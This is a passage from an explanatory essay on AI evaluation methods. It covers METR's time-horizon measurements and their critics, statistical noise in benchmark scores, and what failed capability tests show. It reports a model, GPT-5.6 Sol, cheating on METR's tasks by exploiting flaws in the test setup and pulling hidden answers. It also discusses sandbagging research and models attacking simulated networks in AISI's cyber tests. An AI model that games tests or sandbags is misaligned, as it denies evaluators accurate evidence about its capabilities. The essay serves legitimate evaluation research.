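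In one of METR's own experiments, changing a task made it more than twice as long by METR's measure but easier for OpenAI's o1. The task was to find a fact in a folder of research reports. When the researchers replaced the file names with meaningless ones and stopped naming the report in the question, the human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, and o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the report's name as given in the question, which didn't quite match the name in the files, and then guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

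Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible curve, which was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

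Part of the flat stretch may come from how METR timed people. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. One task can therefore be measured as longer than another mostly because its instructions are longer.

The flat stretch is an example of a problem that Lewis (2026) raised for all capability scales in *General capability*. Equal steps on the scale need not be equal gains in ability. The flat stretch could make progress look too fast while the leading models were moving through it, roughly from GPT-4 in 2023 to early 2025. It can't explain the growth since then, which all happened above that range. On METR's current figures, the horizon went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5,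 which Anthropic released nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

### Whose hours?

The contractors were skilled, but they came to each task knowing nothing about the project behind it. To test how much this matters, METR used a few real problems from its own software. The people who maintained the code fixed these problems 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

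The AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. If the ratio from this small experiment held generally, a 4-hour horizon would correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well.

The agreement between models and contractors may also be partly a coincidence, since they struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the code. One problem only required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in less than five minutes, but the models never completed it in about 30 attempts.

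Another difficulty is that METR leaves out people's failed attempts, partly because contractors often gave up for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded moving on to an easier task. This makes hard tasks look shorter, because METR uses only the times of people who solved them quickly enough. If three people solve a problem in two hours and three others give up after six, METR records a length of two hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

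Kwa and colleagues also calculated a 50% horizon for the contractors. It was about an hour and a half, even though they could spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model with an 8-hour horizon matches a person who has eight hours to spend, since METR's task lengths are based only on people who succeeded.

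More human attempts would help, but they are expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating how hard tasks are from models' results, matching those estimates to known human times, and using the match to predict human times for new tasks. This could save a lot of money, but it assumes that human time is linked to AI difficulty, so evaluators couldn't use the predicted times to check whether that link holds.

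### What kind of work?

METR's tasks are mostly about software, and horizons in other fields can be very different. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble seeing what was there. A METR note estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that models' success was unrelated to a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and the note's author doesn't know why.

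Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work "messy", such as unclear scoring, limited resources, an environment that changes during the task and mistakes that can't be undone. With one point for each feature, their longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

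For each extra point of messiness, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. But models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is decent evidence that progress isn't limited to tidy tasks, although it can't show what happens on work much messier than anything in the set.

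METR's tasks are scored automatically, which may be the most important difference between them and ordinary work. Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so models get a lot of practice at tasks like METR's. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

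### Why the trend is more secure than the level

Many of these problems affect the horizon far more than the rate at which it grows. If every task really took half as long as METR recorded, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

This also matters for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues chose a month of human work, or 167 hours, as a milestone because a system that could do month-long projects might transform society or cause catastrophic harm. Reaching it from o1's horizon of 39 minutes would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the past rate. If the true horizon were half as long, the milestone would arrive only 0.6 years later, but if each doubling took twice as long, it would arrive 4.8 years later.

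In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move time horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more serious. METR encountered one when it repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs that came with time estimates. For repairs in the shortest category, "under 15 minutes", METR used a typical time of 3.9 minutes. Its contractors then tried four of these repairs and typically took 33 minutes. Older models could do little except the easy repairs, so their estimated horizons were far too short, which made later progress look faster than it was. Horizons appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks over the same period.

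The same thing could happen with METR's longest tasks, many of which also have estimated times. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the published data can't rule out. In that case METR would have understated the length of those tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

METR saw the effect of its choice of tasks in January 2026, when it expanded the set from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both sets of results:

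| Model | Horizon on the old set | Horizon on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The new figures are mostly within the old margins of error. But the estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. This is the kind of problem Wallach and colleagues describe. Without a precise definition of the work the tasks should represent, we can't tell which doubling time is closer to the truth.

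### Beyond the longest tasks

A curve can locate a model's 50% point well only if there are plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. The expanded set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

By early 2026 this had become a practical problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by year's end. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that the forecast had been much too low, but didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

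When a model passes most of the tasks, technical choices in fitting the curve also start to matter. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. This penalty tends to flatten the curve, so that it reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, its horizon is about 8 hours with a slope of 0.7 per doubling of task length, but nearly 14 hours with a slope of 0.5. Results on tasks much longer than 14 hours would show which slope is right, but METR had hardly any such tasks.

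In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

METR (2026) then had a different kind of trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June it reported that the model had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using methods that the task forbids. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

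| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures, which gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model. The horizon is supposed to measure capability, but here it also depended on the model's propensity to cheat.

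METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on the trend that the measurement was meant to test. METR had also agreed to let OpenAI review and approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions.

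### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage by finding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new results with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and more open-ended ones, some of which test judgement.

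At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold each year, compared with a little more than threefold when they double every seven months. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, models would reach the one-month milestone in about one year instead of two.

The main weakness of the earlier set probably still applies, because the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. Suppose estimators are right about 10-hour tasks but put 40-hour tasks at 80 hours. Progress from 10 to 40 hours, which is two doublings, would then look like three. If that progress took 10.8 months, METR would report a doubling time of 3.6 months when the true figure was 5.4. The true doubling time would still be shorter than the original seven months, so even an error of this size wouldn't overturn the broad conclusion.

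### What the authors still defend

The day after the update, Naam (2026) wrote in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's results on real work look nothing like the forecasts people make from METR's chart. Naam took figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI on their own internal work and compared them with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with the help of the Epoch index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

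Some of that gap is expected given METR's own caveats. If the companies count the hours of staff who know their own projects, the difference between insiders and contractors could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Messier work could explain some of the rest. Naam also criticizes the extrapolations, which go well beyond what METR has measured.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This finding is harder for METR to answer, because a constant difference between insiders and contractors can't explain a widening gap, and METR's researchers trust the growth rate more than any other part of their work. But four months at one company is a short record, and its staff may have changed the kind of work they gave to AI during that time.

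METR's note had already conceded much of what critics say about individual horizons. The published figure for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the note's author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A horizon of a given length also doesn't mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. And doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over.

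The author still defends the method as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people and to estimate how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks. The author considers the paper's most important results to be a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date at which that trend would reach one month of work, around 2030. The doubling time is well supported, since horizons have grown by a factor of more than 10,000 since 2019 and no plausible error in the human times could produce that. The date already looks too late, because horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, according to the same note, or a doubling every three and a half months.

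The author is also wary of claims about horizons of months or years. People usually work together on projects of that length, while every task in METR's set at the time was self-contained. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works without supervision. METR had no tasks that involved interacting with a person, so the author saw no right answer as to which of these it would mean.

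## How much would a score change if the test were run again?

METR publishes an uncertainty interval with each time horizon, but Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark scores are reported without one. How much a score would change depends on what differs between runs. Evaluators could ask the model the same questions again, write new questions, reword the instructions, use a different AI model as the grader, or run the test on a different computer. The usual error bar covers only some of these sources of variation.

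### The standard error

Take a model that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly. The standard error is roughly how far its score would typically be from the one it would get with unlimited questions of the same kind:

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

With a score s of 0.8 and n = 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, either way, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions. For Claude Opus 4's result on Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions, the interval extends about 17 points either way.

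The formula assumes that the questions are independent. In a reading test with five questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may get all five wrong. If the questions come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the squared standard error is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The interval for the score of 400 then extends about 6 percentage points either way, the same as for a test with 167 independent questions.

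Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on real results. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for which questions share a passage roughly tripled the standard error of DROP scores, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A similar adjustment nearly doubled the standard error of scores on MGSM, which has the same 250 school mathematics problems in several languages.

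### The same questions or new ones?

Suppose two models both score 400 out of 500. The first always gets the same 400 questions right, while the second has an 80% chance of getting each question right. If they repeat the test, the first will score exactly 400 again, but the second's score could easily move by 3 points. With 500 new questions of the same kind, either score could move that much.

An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a claim is about the questions in the test or about a wider population of questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on the test's own questions benchmark accuracy and accuracy across the wider population generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for someone who wants to know which problems on a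 fixed list a model can solve. A conclusion that the model is good at science requires generalized accuracy, which usually has a wider uncertainty interval. Two models' scores can differ clearly on a benchmark without providing enough evidence that the models would differ on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. These resemble the item response models behind the Epoch index, but they treat the difficulty of each question as a random draw from a population. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science test. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the estimates were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data, and evaluators can check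 only some of them.

The method also separates how much questions differ in difficulty from how much a model's answers to the same question vary. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on a test of whether arguments are logically valid. They answered each table problem more consistently, but the table problems differed more in difficulty. The table score would therefore tend to change more than the logic score if the questions were replaced, but less if the same questions were rerun.

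The wider population of questions is often imaginary. Miller calls it "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and few benchmark designers draw their questions at random. Without random sampling, the formula still gives an interval, but nobody can say exactly which questions the interval applies to.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can get a more precise comparison by looking at each question separately. Here are two models' results on 500 questions:

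| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 370 | 30 |
| Model A wrong | 15 | 85 |

Model A scores 80% and model B 77%. If they had taken separate tests, the interval for the 3-point difference would extend 5.1 points either way, so the lead could easily be chance. But the models had the same result on 455 questions, and only the other 45 separate them. A paired comparison uses this:

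SE = √((d − D²) / n)

Here d is the share of questions that exactly one model got right (0.09) and D is the difference in scores (0.03). The interval now extends 2.6 points either way, so model A is probably better on questions like these. If model A alone had got 60 questions right and model B alone had got 45, the lead would still be 3 points, but the interval would extend 4 points either way.

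Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that score about 50%, a difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, and 8 points with it. If evaluators also average over many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Leaderboard readers can't pair or average results this way from total scores, which is another reason to publish individual results.

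### Randomness in the answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Miller advises against setting it to zero to reduce noise. At zero, a model that would otherwise get one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may always pass the first and always fail the second. The evaluator can no longer tell that both were close calls, and has tested the model under conditions that users may not share. It is better to ask each question several times and average the results. Wang found that when two models are compared, random variation in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions.

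AI agents' scores also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because the computers that run the models can round numbers or group requests differently each time. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions.

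The standard deviation between runs was often about 1.5 points. Two runs of the same agent will then differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, so a 2-point gain in a single run is weak evidence of progress. Scores on a single task can vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, reports that one agent's scores ranged from 0 to 0.68 over three runs of the same task, although the software started in the same state each time.

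An average can also leave out what matters for safety. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% matters to an attacker who can keep trying, while the 15.5% matters more to someone who relies on the agent for daily work.

### Does the wording still matter?

In 2024, Apollo Research cited a finding that changes in prompt formatting moved an open model's accuracy by up to 76 points. The model was LLaMA-2-13B, from 2023, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Apollo also cited Anthropic's finding that small changes to a prompt, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could move a score by about 5 points.

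Later models also show large effects. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. MMLU scores for three small open models varied by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 79% with one character and 33% with another. But these are gaps between the best and worst of 30 characters. GPT-4o averaged 69%, and its worst result alone accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores.

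Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts and compared conventional automatic scoring with an AI judge that had the correct answers. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across prompts was 28 points with conventional scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. Human graders closely agreed with the judge. Stable totals can still hide changes in individual answers. On a sample of GPQA-Diamond questions, one model was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12 for only 52% of the questions.

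The best evidence on newer models comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
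| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Typical changes would lower scores less than these worst cases, and GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning. Typos also make a question harder to read, so a lower score doesn't mean the original score was wrong. Differences of this size are far below 76 points, but they can still reorder models with similar scores. Among six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

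Most of this evidence comes from capability tests. *EvalSafetyGap* treats similar sensitivity in safety tests as a possibility that researchers still need to check. Answers to questions about a model's values may be less stable than answers to questions with a correct answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites several studies in which the order or labels of the options strongly affected the answers.

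### The judge and the computer

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that evaluators increasingly rely on AI judges. The judge that Hua and colleagues used only had to compare an answer with the correct one. Deciding whether a reply is safe is harder because there may be no agreed answer to compare it with.

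In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI judges rated 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 17%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Three judges are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but judges remained the main source of variation when Messing left out any one of them.

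More questions can't average out the strictness of a single judge. A simplified version of Messing's formula shows why:

Var(score) = σ²(questions) / N + σ²(judges) / M

N is the number of questions and M the number of judges. Suppose results on single questions have a standard deviation of 40 points, and the judges' average scores have one of 3 points:

| Design | Usual 95% interval | Interval including judges |
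|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 1 judge | ±3.5 points | ±6.8 points |
| 5,000 questions, 1 judge | ±1.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| 500 questions, 3 judges | ±3.5 points | ±4.9 points |

Using ten times as many questions makes the usual interval look much more precise, but the interval still doesn't account for the choice of judge. Messing found this problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI replies is better. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Using several judges helps, but they may all make the same mistake, so evaluators still need to check them against human ratings.

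Noise also lets developers raise a score by choosing what to report. Before Llama 4 came out, Chatbot Arena tested 27 private versions of it, and only the best result became public. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score will on average be too high by about two standard deviations of the noise.

An agent's score can depend on the computing resources available to it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under different resource limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, extra capacity helped mainly by preventing crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent solve some tasks with methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages instead of writing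 a short program. The benchmark's designers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Messing's reanalysis of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard supports this caution. The published intervals, which covered only reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included variation between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

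### Can a test show that failures are rare?

Apollo Research hoped that a mature evaluation could guarantee that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 in normal use. If failures have probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the guarantee with 95% confidence, evaluators need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5% when p is 1 in 10,000:

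n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

If one failure occurs, the guarantee requires about 47,000 trials instead. Even with that guarantee, a service that handles a million conversations a day could still have up to 100 failures a day.

The main obstacle is the small number of different tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 trials, but on only 500 tasks. If failure depends on the task rather than on luck, repeating the same tasks adds little information. If none of 500 randomly chosen tasks produced a failure, that would show only that fewer than about 1 task in 167 causes one.

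Trials can also share errors that are unrelated to the tasks. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, so runs made at the same hour are not fully independent. Grading can cause shared errors too. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, evaluators need 60,000 clean trials instead of 30,000, but no number of trials is enough if it always misses one kind of failure.

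The trials must also match the conditions of use, including how often each kind of input occurs, so covering a wide range of inputs is not enough for a guarantee. If 1% of real conversations are very long and the model fails in 2% of those, a test with only short conversations could find no failures even though the true rate was 1 in 5,000, twice the promised limit. People who look for failures make the problem worse, because they concentrate on the inputs where the model is weakest.

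A company with a narrow product, such as a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, could come close to Apollo's guarantee by checking a random sample of 30,000 real conversations. It would have to repeat the check whenever the model or its users changed. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such sample before release.

A test may give a very precise result about the wrong thing. In Messing's example, a toxicity test leaves out coded hate speech, which outsiders may not recognise. If the test found no toxicity in 30,000 trials, the developer would have strong evidence about open abuse but none about coded hate speech.

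## What does a failed test show about what a model can do?

Failing a test is weaker evidence about what a model can do than passing it. A model that breaks into a simulated company network can do so, at least under the test's conditions. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of time, had poor tools or misread an ambiguous instruction. This complicates safety decisions, because a developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards usually has to show that it can't do something.

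AISI also tested OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, the simulated network that OpenAI's two Astra models broke into, and Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI noted that Sol might have got in with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so it did not conclude that Sol was incapable of breaking in.

A passed test can also mislead. METR (2026) describes how Sol cheated on METR's software tasks. In one case, the model put code in its early submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Testers can conclude that a model is able to do a task only after checking how it passed.

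### Would it succeed if it tried?

A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. One traditional philosophical explanation is that the pianist would succeed if they tried. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted this idea in "What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?". On their account, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

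This helps explain why AISI switched off the safeguards. A model that refuses to attack a network hasn't tried, so its refusal is weak evidence about its skill. But it is hard to say what trying means for a model. In practice, testers judge a model by the best performance they can get from it through prompting, tools and training, so the reliability of their verdict depends on how well they elicit that performance.

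Technical definitions of capability rely on success rates. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is a behaviour whose average score stays clearly above a baseline across many similar questions and prompts. A capability is latent if prompting or similar methods can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also looks for stable patterns over groups of similar items, because a single failure may come from an unlucky answer, ambiguous wording or a grading program that misreads the reply.

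These definitions give different results for a model that writes a working attack program once in a thousand attempts. The model lacks the capability under Harding and Sharadin's definition because it isn't reliable. Under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the answer depends on the baseline. One success in a thousand is far above chance, since random text would almost never be a working program, but far below any baseline meant to identify a useful tool. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two limits, one so close to zero that success is practically impossible and a higher one that counts as reliable. The model would probably fall between them, where successes may be "lucky guesses".

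The reason for the low rate also matters. Suppose the attack has ten steps. A model that completes each step half the time will complete all ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, since 0.5¹⁰ is 1/1,024. A second model that always completes nine of the steps, but completes the tenth only once in a thousand attempts, has nearly the same overall rate. If a person can check each step and have the model repeat it until it works, the first model will need an average of about 20 tries across all ten steps, and the second about 1,000. The first model is therefore much more dangerous in the hands of someone who can supervise it.

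Testers can tell these cases apart by helping the model past the earlier steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, calls a model's unaided performance its natural capability. Its intrinsic capability is its performance when the tester supplies correct results for the steps a task depends on. The two can differ a lot. When Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial site, it got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure gives almost no evidence about whether it could have attacked that equipment.

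### The argument from failure to inability

Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks the skills for a serious cyberattack. Any argument of this kind depends on several premises:

- The test tasks are no harder than the real danger.
- The elicitation was close to the best available.
- The model had enough time and computing power.
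- The model was not underperforming deliberately.
- Later improvements will not change the result.

Tests are often easier than the real tasks they represent, which makes failure more informative. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI explaining that its earlier test networks had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. A model that can't break into such a network is unlikely to break into a defended version of it.

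But a test can also be harder than reality. Zero Energy had no internet access and no employees to trick, and the models couldn't choose a target with weaker security, as a criminal can. A model may also fail because the task is faulty, as many benchmark tasks are. The Astra models solved Zero Energy, though, so Sol didn't fail because the task was impossible.

**Elicitation.** OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that better elicitation can greatly improve a model's results. ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI changed the scaffold so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history instead of losing it. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing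 its model at its best, but a failed test is better evidence of inability when the tester has that interest. The leaderboard's standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, but the resulting scores can badly underestimate what a particular model can do.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of task, is a more demanding check. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained one to do as well as possible at biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. This is fairly good evidence that the model can't reach that level, because the researchers did much of what a malicious user might do, but the result depends on one team's skill at training the model.

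A model may fail a task that it could complete with more time or computing power. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy. A 40-hour limit would have turned at least six of its 11 successes into failures. In AISI's April tests, Claude Mythos Preview kept improving with more tokens up to the limit of 100 million, so the tests could not show where the improvement would have stopped. A failure is much better evidence that a model can't do a task if testers raise the budget several times and the model stops making progress well before the limit.

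A test budget should also match what an attacker could spend. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429, which a criminal group could afford.

A model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow instructions to score low on questions about dangerous subjects while doing normally on others. This shows that the models could sandbag when told to, but not that models do it without instructions. To sandbag only during tests, a model would also have to recognise when it is being tested.

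In "Auditing Games for Sandbagging" (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately hide their abilities. One team trained five models, some of them to sandbag, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. However, training on a single correct demonstration of a task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because testers learn about the extra capability either way.

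This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the sandbagging themselves, and the remedy might not work on a model that learned to sandbag in some other way. Testers also need people who can do the task well enough to demonstrate it, and such people will be harder to find as tasks exceed human skill.

**Later improvements.** A claim that models can't do a task can soon become outdated. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. Chance could easily explain that difference. The result on another test, Cooling Tower, is stronger evidence of improvement, because the newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had solved it.

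Prompting methods and tools can also improve without any change to the model. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that many such methods raised benchmark performance as much as training with five times the computation would, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

This is the weakest premise for models that anyone can download. TechInformed describes tests in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed a simulated network attack but failed all 41 tasks that required it to exploit flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser, to run code of the attacker's choosing. The strongest comparison models succeeded in an average of 20. The developer, Moonshot, has since released Kimi K3's weights, so an argument based on those 41 failures would have to allow for every scaffold and fine-tuning method that users might try. With a closed model, the developer can at least repeat the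 tests and tighten the safeguards.

A developer who isn't confident in all five premises can decline to claim that the model can't do something. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra, when it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest rating for cyber capability.

### How many attempts does an attacker get?

A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous if someone can use it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

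P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% | 89% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate the result from a limited number of runs. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a common method in 2021, when they tested a model that wrote computer programs. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is:

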